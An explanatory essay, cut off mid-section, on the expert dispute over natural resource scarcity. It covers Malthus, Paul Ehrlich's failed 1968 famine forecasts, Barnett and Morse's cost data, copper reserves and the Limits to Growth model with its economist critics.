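# Economists, ecologists and the limits of natural resources: a long expert disagreement and what could settle it

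## The dispute, the two camps and the ideas needed to follow it

The long debate over natural resource scarcity, mainly between ecologists and economists, is about whether growth in population and consumption makes resources scarcer and people worse off. Its roots go back to the late eighteenth century, but the modern dispute dates from the late 1960s, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine. Its best-known episode is a bet on metal prices that Ehrlich and two colleagues made with the economist Julian Simon in 1980.

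The limits view, most common among ecologists, is that growth in population and consumption will meet physical or biological limits that invention cannot remove in time. The substitution view, most common among economists, is that rising prices lead people to find new supplies, substitutes and inventions before a resource constrains welfare.

The two camps disagree largely about whether limits on natural resources will constrain people within decades or are so distant that people will have stopped needing the resource by then. Few on either side deny that the planet is finite. Krautkraemer (2005) points out in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity* that if oil consumption grew at any steady rate for long enough, a single year's production would eventually outweigh the Earth. He describes a race between technological progress and diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra unit of labour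 and capital to yield less than the last when applied to a fixed amount of land or ore.

"Worse off" is also ambiguous. Collins (2011) observes in *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* that Simon was mainly concerned with human living conditions, while ecologists often mean the state of the environment. Incomes can rise while reefs die, so each side can be right about the conditions it is concerned with.

### From Malthus to Ehrlich

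Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and one of the first economists, gave the limits view its classic form in 1798. He argued that population tends to grow geometrically and food output only arithmetically. If both start at 1, and population doubles each period while food output rises by 1, then after four periods population is 16 and food output is 5. In his account, families have more children when wages rise above subsistence. More workers then farm the same land, and each adds less to the harvest than the one before. Wages fall until malnutrition, famine and late marriage stop population growth.

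Large parts of the world escaped this trap because farming technology improved much faster than Malthus expected and birth rates fell. People still disagree about what the escape proves. According to Krautkraemer, some credit human ingenuity, while others think humanity has been living off its natural capital, much as a household can live well for some time by spending its savings. Natural capital means the forests, soils, fisheries, minerals and other natural assets that yield benefits year after year.

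The American ornithologist William Vogt revived the warning in *Road to Survival* (1948). According to Barnett's *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity* (1961), Vogt believed that living standards would drop drastically unless world population came down, and that there was no time to wait for people to have fewer children voluntarily.

Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026) brought the argument to a mass audience. He earned a degree in zoology at the University of Pennsylvania and a doctorate in entomology at the University of Kansas, and joined Stanford University in 1959. He mainly studied butterfly populations, the ecology of birds, and how plants and the insects that eat them shape each other's evolution. According to the obituary from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), he and Peter Raven introduced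 the idea of co-evolution in a 1964 paper. He was already an eminent biologist when his 1968 book, *The Population Bomb*, made him famous, and he became a regular guest on American television.

### Barnett and Morse, and Julian Simon

For a long time, people feared or dismissed scarcity with very little measurement to support either view. Barnett complained that nobody had tested whether scarcity was growing because writers took it for granted. He and Chandler Morse, a fellow economist, then tested it in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), which the Washington think tank Resources for the Future financed.

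Barnett and Morse reasoned that if people use the best land and the richest ores first, and nothing offsets this, each tonne of grain or metal should take more and more labour and capital to produce. They therefore calculated how much of both went into a unit of output in American farming, mining, forestry and fishing from 1870 to 1957. The period was a demanding test because population grew fourfold, total output about twentyfold, and the use of minerals about fortyfold.

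The table gives some of their results, as Krautkraemer reproduces them, with the cost in 1929 set at 100.

| Cost per unit of output | 1870–1900 | 1929 | 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals (labour and capital) | 211 | 100 | 47 |
| Agriculture (labour and capital) | 132 | 100 | 66 |
| Non-extractive economy (labour and capital) | 136 | 100 | 68 |
| Sawlogs (labour only) | 59 | 100 | 90 |

The cost of producing minerals fell sharply, and faster than costs in the rest of the economy. Farming costs fell about as fast as those in the rest of the economy. Timber was the exception, since producing a log took about 50% more labour in 1957 than in the late nineteenth century.

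This is strong evidence against the idea that minerals were already getting harder to obtain, but it has gaps. Krautkraemer notes that extraction cost describes only the supply side and the present, so it can fall while demand grows even faster. The measure also left out energy. Output per unit of energy in American mining rose until the mid-1950s and then dropped to half its peak, so part of the saving in labour came from burning more fuel. Barnett's own preliminary figures showed the prices of farm, mine, forest and fishery products rising by about 10 per cent relative to wholesale prices between 1870 and 1956. He counted this as tentative support for the scarcity hypothesis, though he thought the rise was small compared with the short-term swings in the same series.

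*Scarcity and Growth* changed Julian Simon's mind about population growth. Simon (1932–1998) studied experimental psychology at Harvard and took an MBA and a doctorate in business economics at the University of Chicago. He ran a mail-order business for two years before he began teaching at the University of Illinois, and he later moved to the University of Maryland. At first he worried about population growth, and his early articles included advice on marketing birth control. After reading Barnett and Morse, he set out to popularise their findings. He called their work "the great book which was my tutor", according to Econlib's biography.

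Simon went further than his tutors and argued that it makes more sense to treat natural resources as infinite than as finite. His reasoning was that a material becomes a resource only when somebody works out how to use it, and more people means more minds to do so. He liked to quote the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, who remarked that hawks and men both eat chickens, but more hawks mean fewer chickens, while more men mean more chickens.

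### Scarcity and price

The two camps often use the word "scarce" in different senses. Relative scarcity, which prices measure, is how costly one good is compared with others. Absolute scarcity is how much of a resource physically remains compared with what people will need. Wagner and Newman built a teaching exercise around the 1980 wager and report in *The Simon-Ehrlich Bet* (2013) that many students, especially those from outside economics, arrive thinking of scarcity in absolute terms.

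Even absolute scarcity depends on demand, so a finite resource is not necessarily scarce. As Barnett wrote, "Adam and Eve lived in a resource-limited, but not a resource-scarce, world." He also distinguished two kinds of scarcity. In what he called Malthusian scarcity, the total amount of a resource is small relative to demand. In Ricardian scarcity, which he named after the economist David Ricardo, there is no fixed total, but quality declines steadily as people use more. A mining industry faces Ricardian scarcity if it never runs out of ore but has to dig ever poorer rock.

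Economists watch prices because prices take in more than today's digging costs. In the standard theory of a well-managed resource,

P = C + λ

where P is the price of one unit, C is the cost of extracting one more unit, and λ is the user cost, which is chiefly the future benefit that people give up by using the unit now. An owner who expects copper to be dear in ten years has a reason to leave it in the ground, and if many owners do so the price rises today. A price can therefore give early warning of a shortage. The warning is only as good as the owners' expectations, though, and a price can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with geology.

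Comparing prices over time requires the real price, which is corrected for general inflation. A United Nations index of mineral prices rose tenfold between 1950 and 1979, but Barnett, van Muiswinkel and Shechter (1981) found in *Are Minerals Costing More?* that the real increase was about 1.4 per cent a year, or roughly a half over the whole period. Most of that increase came from oil, whose real price trebled in 1974 when the exporting countries took control of supply. Barnett and colleagues estimated that a barrel of Middle Eastern oil still cost less than a dollar to find and produce when it sold for about thirty. Oil had therefore become relatively scarce even though the amount underground had changed little.

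### Copper, and why reserves grow

A mineral's published reserves are the part of its known deposits that miners can extract profitably with present technology and prices. They are often mistaken for the total amount left. Geologists at the United States Geological Survey classify deposits by how certain they are that the ore exists and by whether mining it would be profitable, and they count only ore that meets both criteria as reserves.

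For example, the International Copper Association (2018), an industry body that draws on the Survey's figures, put world copper reserves at 790 million tonnes, about 40 years of mine output at the time. Over the next eight years, miners extracted about 170 million tonnes, which would have left about 620 million if reserves were a fixed stock. But Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, the Survey's annual summary, put reserves at 980 million tonnes, about 43 years of output at the 2025 rate.

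Reserves grow because companies explore, higher prices make poorer ore worth mining, and methods improve. Krautkraemer gives the example of a process that dissolves copper out of ore and recovers it with an electric current. It removed the need for smelting and let companies work low-grade material that earlier miners had thrown away. Companies also have little reason to pay to prove deposits they won't mine for half a century, which helps to explain why the number of years of supply in reserves has changed so little.

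The total amount of copper in the ground is much larger than the reserves. Flanagan reports 1.5 billion tonnes of unextracted copper in identified deposits, including the reserves, and an estimated 3.5 billion tonnes that geologists expect to exist but have not found. The International Copper Association cites an estimate of 300 billion tonnes for the whole resource base, nearly all of which nobody can now mine at a profit.

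So it is wrong to read "43 years of copper left" as a countdown, but growing reserves don't prove that copper can never run short either. Flanagan mentions lower ore grades at several American mines in 2025, which is what Ricardian scarcity would look like. Reserve totals also depend on how reserves are counted. The table lists 100 million tonnes for Australia, but only 27 million under the stricter code that its mining companies use for reporting. The same summary lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cable, and optical fibre as a substitute in telecommunications. The substitution view predicts this kind of replacement.

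### Living resources and harm without a price

Copper is a non-renewable resource because the Earth makes no more of it on a human timescale. Forests and fish stocks are renewable because they replace themselves as long as people harvest them no faster than they grow. The record so far suggests that renewable resources run short first, though one might expect the reverse. Timber was Barnett and Morse's one exception, and Krautkraemer cites an estimate that people had over-harvested 75 per cent of the world's fisheries.

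Ownership explains much of this. A mine's owner gains by keeping ore for later, but a crew that leaves fish in the open sea to breed mostly leaves them for other crews.

Ecologists use the idea of carrying capacity, the largest population an environment can support indefinitely. When a population overshoots, it grows past that number and then declines. A biologist can apply the idea directly to butterflies in a meadow, but it is harder to apply to people because they change their crops, their fuels and how much each of them consumes, which changes the capacity. Simon thought that people raise it as their numbers grow. Holders of the limits view reply that people can also lower it by wearing out the soils and fisheries they depend on.

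They can do so without any warning from the market when the damage is an externality, a harm to people outside a transaction that is not included in the price. Farmers irrigated their crops with water that would have reached the Aral Sea, in Central Asia. The sea shrank and 20 of its 24 fish species disappeared, as Krautkraemer recounts, but the price of the crops did not reflect the loss of the fish.

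Externalities make prices harder to interpret as evidence of scarcity, because a price that leaves out environmental damage is too low and rises when the law makes producers pay for that damage. This happened in the United States in the 1970s, when new statutes on air pollution and surface mining raised the cost of extraction. Barnett attributed the price increases of those years to regulation and government intervention. Hall and Hall (1984), in *Concepts and Measures of Scarcity*, thought the same increases reflected a real scarcity of clean air and usable land, which earlier prices had left out and the new laws had revealed.

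### Camps and disciplines

The labels "ecologists" and "economists" are convenient, but the two camps are tendencies and do not coincide with the disciplines. Malthus was an economist, and so was Stanley Jevons, who warned in 1865 that the rising cost of coal would undermine British industry. Barnett found that some economists of his own day, including Joseph Spengler, expected scarcity to worsen, and he suspected that the public had learned its fear of scarcity largely from economists. Kenneth Boulding, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, three of the best-known holders of the limits view in the later twentieth century, were economists who argued from physics and ecology against their own profession.

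Barnett and colleagues also drew support from outside economics, from H. E. Goeller and the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had used evidence from geology and technology to question whether minerals must become scarcer. Simon took more extreme positions than most economists who shared his general outlook. Much of the substitution view therefore does not depend on his claims, and much of ecology similarly does not depend on Ehrlich's forecasts.

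The camps would converge if their probabilities for a stated outcome by a stated date moved closer together as evidence came in. They could still disagree about policy, or about how much a coral reef is worth.

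## The famine forecasts of 1968 and what happened

Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine is a good first test of the limits view because it included a date and a rough number. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever crash programmes governments began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. His wife Anne, also a biologist, co-wrote the book, though only his name appeared on the cover. It sold more than two million copies, according to a historian's article in The Conversation (2018).

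### Predictions and scenarios

Ehrlich mixed firm predictions with imagined futures, and only the predictions can fairly count as failures. He predicted that food production in poor countries would keep falling behind population until mass starvation followed. He estimated that at least 3.5 million people would starve in 1968 and called this a handful compared with the number who would be starving a decade or so later, though he declined to guess the exact toll. He was just as firm about India, calling its government's hope of growing all the country's food by 1971 a fantasy. He also quoted Raymond Ewell, whom he presented as an expert, as saying he could not see how India would feed another 200 million people by 1980.

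Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million extra deaths over ten years, the annual death rate in a world of about four billion people would have risen from 12 per thousand to about 17.

The imagined futures are three scenarios for the following fifteen years or so. In one, China and the United States go to war over South-East Asia, and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. Another has a plague that kills 65 per cent of Egyptians, a smog that kills 90,000 people in Los Angeles, and a nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which Ehrlich offered as the cheerful one, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt and as many as half a billion people starve. (He called this a fifth of the world's population. It was about a seventh.)

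He told readers that these scenarios were possibilities and that none would come true as stated, so it would be unfair to count the plague or the smog as a failed prediction. But he also wrote that the scenarios described the kinds of disasters that would occur, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic one than the third, which suggests how large a toll he had in mind.

In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich changed the opening page to say the famines would come in the 1970s and 1980s.

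### Why carrying capacity looked fixed

Ehrlich's argument follows a model that ecologists use for animals in a limited habitat, the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the population, dN/dt is how fast it is growing, r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the carrying capacity. The bracket is the share of the room left. Take a meadow that can support 1,000 butterflies, with r at 0.5 a year. A population of 100 grows at a rate of 45 a year, a population of 500 at 125, and a population of 900 at 45. Growth stops at 1,000, and at 1,200 the bracket is negative, so the population shrinks at a rate of 120 a year.

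The equation gives only the difference between births and deaths, so growth can stop because births fall or because deaths rise. Ehrlich called these the "birth rate solution" and the "death rate solution", and thought it was already too late to avoid the second. In the simple equation, a growing population levels off gradually at K. It can overshoot and collapse only if there is a delay between crowding and its effect on births. Ehrlich pointed to such a delay, since about 40 per cent of people in poor countries were under 15 and many future parents were therefore already alive.

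K is a constant in the equation, and the dispute with economists is largely about whether it is a constant for people. Ehrlich accepted that more food could "stretch" K, but he rejected most ways of producing more as too slow or too small. Most unfarmed land lacked water or good soil, and cleared soil in the tropics could harden into rock-like laterite. Even if the industry's most hopeful predictions came true, he wrote, desalting plants worldwide could supply at most 20 billion gallons of water a day in 1984, when the United States alone would need 600 billion. The sea could provide little extra food because only 10 to 20 per cent of the energy in food passes from one step of a food chain to the next. At 10 per cent, 1,000 calories of plants become 100 calories of insect, 10 of trout and 1 of human being. A very large increase in food from the sea would therefore require farming microscopic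 sea plants, which nobody knew how to do.

### Impact, population, affluence and technology

In 1971 Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren published a formula for environmental damage in the journal *Science*:

I = P × A × T

In the formula I = P × A × T, I is the impact on the environment, P is population, A is affluence (consumption per person), and T is the impact of each unit of consumption, which depends on technology. The formula is useful for tracking how changes in these factors combine. If population grows by half, consumption per person doubles and the impact of each unit falls to a third, total impact stays the same, because 1.5 × 2 × ⅓ = 1. A country can also cancel the gains from cleaner technology by consuming more.

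In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, published in *Nature*, Dorling (2026) repeats an old objection to the formula impact = population × affluence × technology. Affluence is total consumption divided by population, so population cancels out and impact equals consumption times technology. He concludes that impact has nothing to do with population. The algebra is right, but the conclusion does not follow. Technology is itself defined as impact divided by consumption, so cancelling again gives "impact equals impact". The formula is true by definition, so rearranging it cannot show whether population matters. That depends on whether a smaller population would consume less in total, which is a question for evidence.

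The formula also does not show how its factors affect one another. Birth rates tend to fall as incomes rise, for example, so a change in A can change P. The biologist Barry Commoner saw faulty technology as the main source of environmental problems, as Kovarik (2026) recounts in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, while Ehrlich also wanted to reduce population growth and consumption. Both men could accept the formula and still disagree. Because the formula does not include K, it cannot show how much impact is too much.

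### What happened to food and population

The table uses figures from a hostile obituary, Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), but Ehrlich's admirers also accept that the mass famines did not come.

| Measure | Then | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion (1968) | 8.3 billion (2026) |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | 12 (1968) | 8 (2023) |
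| Life expectancy at birth | 57 years (1968) | 73 years (2023) |
| Share of people undernourished | 37% (1969–71) | 8.2% (2024) |

Life expectancy is a better guide than the death rate, which also depends on how many old people a country has. The fall in undernourishment is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure covers only developing countries and the later one seems to cover the whole world. Well over 600 million people still do not have enough to eat.

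Reason also reports that calories available per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. Since population more than doubled over the same period, the world's total food supply must have roughly tripled. World averages can hide regions that do worse. A reader commenting on Noahpinion's essay *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* pointed to data in which Africa's food supply per person had been falling since 2014.

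Famines did strike in the 1970s, in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere, but they killed hundreds of thousands or millions of people rather than hundreds of millions.

Deaths from hunger in ordinary years are much harder to count. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, gives about 212,000 deaths from hunger and malnutrition in 2019. The article in The Conversation gives 8,500 deaths of young children from malnutrition every day, or about 3 million a year. The lower figure probably includes only deaths with malnutrition as the recorded cause, while the higher one also includes children who died of infections because hunger had weakened them. Ehrlich ran into the same problem in 1968, when he quoted one estimate of 3.5 million deaths worldwide and another of 5 million among Indian children alone. Anyone betting on hunger deaths would first have to agree on a definition. But a wider definition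 raises the count for 1968 as well as for later years, so it doesn't make a forecast of a steep increase correct.

### Why the famines did not come

The main reason was the Green Revolution, a campaign in which governments and research institutes brought high-yielding wheat and rice, along with pesticides and machinery, to farmers in poor countries. Traditional wheat grows tall and tends to fall over when farmers fertilise it heavily. Breeders produced shorter plants that stay upright and put more of their growth into grain.

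Ehrlich knew about the new grains but misjudged how quickly and reliably they would work. He wrote in the book that they could at least double yields under proper growing conditions, and that no other current programme had more potential to reduce the coming famines. He cited an estimate that farmers had already planted 16 million acres of them in the 1967–68 season. But he worried that breeders had tested the new varieties too briefly and that pests or disease might destroy them, so he advised planning on the more pessimistic estimates. His defenders sometimes treat his error as bad luck. *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026), from the campaign group he co-founded in 1968 as Zero Population Growth, calls the boost in yields "unforeseeable".

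The book even contains an example of the mechanism that economists rely on. Ehrlich quotes Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, who reported that very high rice prices in the past year had made farmers more interested in planting improved varieties, as the substitution view predicts. High prices were only part of the cause, since governments and research institutes did much to develop and distribute the seed, and many of the scientists involved did the work because they feared hunger.

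Trade and aid helped India through the worst years before the new grains spread. In 1966, after bad monsoons, the United States shipped India nine million tons of wheat, a quarter of the American crop.

Birth rates also fell, which Ehrlich had thought very unlikely without drastic measures. He knew that they had fallen in industrial countries and were falling in Taiwan and South Korea, but he thought it foolish to expect the same in the rest of Asia, Africa or Latin America. At the growth rate of 1968, when population was doubling every 37 years, the world would now have more than 10 billion people instead of 8.3 billion. In over half of all countries, women now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number that would keep the population steady. Forecasters were still underestimating the fall in 2018, when the United Nations was projecting 11.2 billion people in 2100. In 2024 it projected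 that the population would peak at just over 10 billion around 2080 and then decline.

Noahpinion attributes much of the fall in fertility to urbanisation, education and new contraceptives that people chose to use. Coercion seems to have added little. China's fertility had already dropped steeply before the one-child policy began around 1980, and did not fall much further for another decade. India's mass sterilisation campaign of 1975 made no visible difference to a slow decline already under way. National trends can't rule out a small effect, but they do rule out the idea that coercion averted the famines.

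Ehrlich had considered whether raising food production or slowing population growth could prevent famine. He doubted that either effort would succeed and thought it would be foolish to plan as if both would, but both largely did.

### The defences

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026. His obituaries agree that he overstated the threat of famine, but disagree about almost everything else. Reason calls him "never right but never in doubt". Dorling admires his work on butterflies and plants but thinks his emphasis on population has not proved justified. Kovarik, who is much more sympathetic, calls the warnings overstated but plausible at the time, and notes that older scientists, such as the oceanographer Roger Revelle, had also warned that population might outgrow food.

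The Ehrlichs conceded less. Paul Ehrlich agreed in *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, a Publishers Weekly interview about forty years after the book, that the Green Revolution had been more successful than they expected. But in *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the book's basic message was even more important than in 1968. According to Kovarik, Ehrlich said that year that the book had been "way too optimistic" because of problems such as climate change and toxic pollution.

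The common defence of a failed warning, that it helped to avert the harm, is weak in this case. Farmers had planted the 16 million acres of new grain before Ehrlich's book came out in May 1968, so the book can't have prompted them. Norman Borlaug and the other plant breeders were already working on the problem because they were worried about hunger. The wider worry about population, which Vogt and others had spread since the 1940s, deserves some credit for that, but Ehrlich's forecast does not. The forecast's wording also weakens the defence, because Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would starve whatever governments did. If he had written that they would starve unless governments acted, the governments' success would be compatible with his being right.

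The defence is stronger for birth control. Dorling credits the book with helping to make contraception available around the world and supporting women's right to control their fertility, including through abortion. Fear of food shortages also led some governments to act. Noahpinion cites Iran, whose religious leaders set up a voluntary and very effective family planning programme in the 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the book.

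Borlaug offered Ehrlich some support. In his 1970 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, Kovarik reports, he said that the Green Revolution was only a temporary reprieve and that population control was also essential. His arithmetic was right. If a population doubles every 25 years, doubling yields keeps people as well fed as before for 25 years, and then farmers have to double yields again. But the reprieve is temporary only if growth continues at that pace, and the world's population growth rate has more than halved since the late 1960s. Farmers may well need to produce more food for the next half-century or so, but the population is no longer doubling every generation.

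The most serious defence of Ehrlich's forecasts is that people escaped famine by damaging the climate, the soil and other species. Ehrlich wrote about pesticides, polluted rivers and carbon dioxide in 1968, so this defence is not purely an afterthought. But he explained that he had left out the passenger pigeon and the California condor to concentrate on what affected human beings most directly. Counting the decline of wildlife in his favour now means judging him by a different measure from the one he chose.

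The evidence on wildlife is mixed. Noahpinion cites the Living Planet Index, which tracks the populations of more than 5,000 vertebrate species and has fallen steeply over the past half-century. Reason cites ecologists at the University of Arizona who found that extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago. Both findings can be true, because animals can become much rarer without their species dying out.

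Climate change is a better case for Ehrlich because it harms people directly. The article in The Conversation quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which named economic and population growth as the most important drivers of rising emissions from fossil fuels. It also mentions scientists who expect farming that depends on pesticides and single crops to backfire eventually. That could still happen, but it would not make the 1968 forecast correct, because it is a new forecast that needs its own date and number.

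### Compulsion and its cost

Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States through incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Most of his domestic proposals were financial, such as extra tax for each child and prizes for childless couples. He also discussed putting sterilising drugs in the water supply, but rejected the idea because no suitable drug existed and the public would not accept it. He still wanted a federal agency to fund research that might produce such a drug. He thought television could be used to tell people in poor countries that their food supplies depended on their cooperation.

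Governments in Asia went much further. Indian officials sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure or by force. Chinese officials enforced the one-child policy with fines, and in many cases with forced abortions and sterilisations. Dorling says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged both programmes and that Ehrlich never expressed regret, but gives no evidence for the link.

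The link may be looser than that. India had run an official birth control programme since 1951. Ehrlich himself reported in 1968 that Indians had recently been discussing compulsory sterilisation for every father of three or more children, so the idea was circulating there before his book came out. Noahpinion names a different Western book, *The Limits to Growth*, as the important influence on China, and adds that both governments knew without being told by Americans that they were struggling to feed huge populations. Compulsion would probably have happened without Ehrlich, and this evidence shows at most that he helped make it respectable.

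In his last chapter, Ehrlich considered what would follow if he was wrong. He compared his advice to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because a mistaken believer loses nothing. If his forecasts failed, Ehrlich wrote, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier" because of the effort. But he also supported a plan by the brothers William and Paul Paddock to sort hungry countries as army doctors sort the wounded, and to send no more food to those they judged beyond saving. The Paddocks thought India was probably one of them. If the American government had taken this advice, Indians would have starved because of a false forecast.

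## The Limits to Growth model and the economists' criticism

Ehrlich had concentrated on food. Four years after his book, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) described a computer model in which food, minerals, pollution, industry and population all affect one another. In every simulation that let population and industry keep growing, both collapsed before 2100.

The authors belonged to a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that Dennis Meadows directed. They worked for the Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy scientists, officials and businessmen that the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei had brought together in 1968. Their model, World3, grew out of a simpler one that Jay Forrester, also at MIT, had published in *World Dynamics* (1971).

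### Stocks, loops and delays

World3 has five main stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time: population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. The computer starts from values for 1900, works out how much each stock changes in a short period, adds the change, and repeats this until it reaches 2100. Each stock is a world total. All minerals and fuels count as one resource, and long-lived pollutants such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides count as one pollutant. The model has no countries, trade or politics.

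Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for new factories. Other loops hold growth back. When population grows faster than the food supply, each person has less to eat and the death rate rises. Industry uses up resources, and as the remaining ores get poorer, extracting them takes a larger share of capital. Pollution from farms and factories shortens lives and reduces harvests. Rising incomes also lead parents to want fewer children, but only after a generation or two.

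Delays like this one produce overshoot. Suppose a pollutant does no visible harm until 20 years after its release, and people stop increasing emissions as soon as they see harm. If emissions grow by 4 per cent a year, they will by then be 2.2 times the level that caused the harm, compared with 1.2 times if they grow by 1 per cent. In a simulation by Meadows and colleagues, farmers begin to cut their use of the insecticide DDT in 1970 and stop using it in 2000, but the amount in fish keeps rising for more than ten years and does not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

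A population that overshoots its carrying capacity can settle back to it. It falls further if it has lowered the carrying capacity, as deer do when they overgraze their range and the soil washes away. In World3, growth lowers the carrying capacity by using up resources and eroding farmland, so the population falls further.

### The standard run and its variants

For their "standard run", the modellers assumed that people's values and the way the world economy worked would stay much as they had been since 1900. They also assumed that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use.

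In this run, population grows from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, as it did in reality. About 95 per cent of the resources are still in the ground in 1970, but industry keeps growing and uses them up ever faster. More capital then has to go into mining, and industry shrinks once too little is left to replace factories and machines as they wear out. Farms and hospitals depend on industry for fertiliser, fuel and equipment, so they decline too. Population continues to rise for a while because so many people are young, then falls as food and medical care run short. According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, food and industrial output per person both peak in 2015, and pollution peaks in 2035 at 11 times its level in the 1970s.

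The modellers then tried more hopeful assumptions.

| Assumption | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts new resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
| The same, with crop yields also doubled | Pollution, because industry grows so much |
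| All of these, with perfect birth control | Food shortage, depletion and pollution together |

*The Limits to Growth* also includes a run in which population stays constant after 1975 but industry keeps growing, and industry still collapses when resources run out. The modellers found a stable outcome only when they combined better technology with small families and a deliberate limit on industrial output, as Herrington (2021) explains in *Update to limits to growth*.

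Nearly all the technologies in the table are one-time improvements, while growth continues. If pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter, total pollution is back where it started once output has quadrupled, which takes 35 years at 4 per cent growth. But if pollution per unit of output fell by 4 per cent every year, total pollution would not rise at all. Much of the argument with economists was about whether technology is better described as improving once or as improving every year.

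### How long reserves last

None of the book's simulations shows the world running out of important minerals by about 1990, although critics often say the book predicted this. The idea probably comes from a table showing how long known reserves would last.

Let s be the number of years that reserves would last if use stayed constant, and suppose that use instead grows at a rate r. Total use over T years is then (e^(rT) − 1)/r times the first year's use. Reserves run out when this equals s, which gives

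T = ln(1 + rs)/r

With 100 years of reserves and 3 per cent growth, 1 + rs is 4, the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and T is about 46 years. *The Limits to Growth* gives this calculation for 19 resources, including the following.

| Resource | Years at constant use | Growth in use per year | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
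| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 6.4% | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |

*The Limits to Growth* makes its main point in the last column, and it is a good one. When use of a resource grows exponentially, even a huge discovery delays depletion only a little.

The calculation failed as a forecast, though, because it implied that copper would run out in about 1991. Reserves in 1970 were 308 million tons, and 36 years' supply implies use of about 8.6 million tons a year. Mines produced about 23 million tonnes in 2025, so growth averaged about 1.8 per cent a year instead of 4.6. If growth had been steady at 1.8 per cent, miners would have extracted roughly 800 million tonnes over the period, more than twice the 1970 reserves. Yet reserves rose to 980 million tonnes over the same period.

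The formula leaves out additions to reserves. To keep the number of years of supply constant while use grows, companies have to add 1 + rs tonnes for every tonne they mine. For copper, with about 40 years of supply and 1.8 per cent growth, that comes to 1.7 tonnes, and the figures above imply that companies added slightly more. Anyone who applied the formula each year would therefore have always found copper two or three decades from exhaustion. Companies can't add reserves at this rate for ever because the earth's crust is finite, but the formula doesn't show when they will have to stop.

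Meadows and colleagues knew that the calculation was too simple. They wrote that real supplies would depend on ore grades, costs, mining technology and substitution, and they built a separate model of a metal like chromium that included all of these. In that model the metal lasted 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20 more. But they also called the figures that assumed growing use the "probable lifetime" of each resource, so it is partly understandable that readers took them for forecasts.

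The chromium model largely fits the substitution view. As the metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use it more carefully and switch to other metals where they can. Mining stops with about 5 per cent of the ore still in the ground, and the metal goes out of use without the economy having to collapse. World3 cannot reproduce this outcome for resources as a whole because it has only one resource, so there is nothing to switch to.

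### The economists' criticism

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, attacked Forrester's earlier model in a 1973 article, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". According to the essay *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, Forrester's model had "effectively predicted" a collapse of world population early in the twenty-first century. Ugo Bardi, who wrote a book about the controversy, thinks Nordhaus was broadly attacking *The Limits to Growth* as well.

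World3's curve for the effect of pollution on life expectancy illustrates the complaint about data. The modellers had hardly any worldwide evidence for this effect, so they drew several plausible curves and tried them in the model. The choice made little difference to the overall pattern, and they settled on a curve in which ten times the pollution of 1970 has almost no effect and a hundred times has a large one. An economist would normally estimate such a curve statistically from observations. The modellers replied that leaving pollution out would have meant assuming it was harmless, which was surely further from the truth.

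Other economists objected that World3 had no price mechanism. As Herrington recounts, Robert Solow argued that scarcity would raise resource prices and encourage substitution, and that pollution would lead to regulation and taxes. His argument about scarcity has held up well for copper, but the one about pollution depends on governments, whose record is worse. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, mostly indirect, amount to 6.4 per cent of world output.

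*Models of Doom* (1973), by Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt of the University of Sussex, was a book-length critique of World3. The Sussex group thought the modellers had underestimated people's ability to invent solutions to environmental problems. The group also judged the model inadequate by the standards of linear modelling, in which effects are proportional to their causes. John Sterman, a specialist in this kind of simulation at MIT, later replied that those standards were wrong for a model built from feedback and delays.

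Nordhaus returned to the subject when the modellers published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, complained that the new version had almost the same structure as the old one, and again left out continuing technological progress. He showed how much this mattered with an equation small enough to solve by hand:

Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

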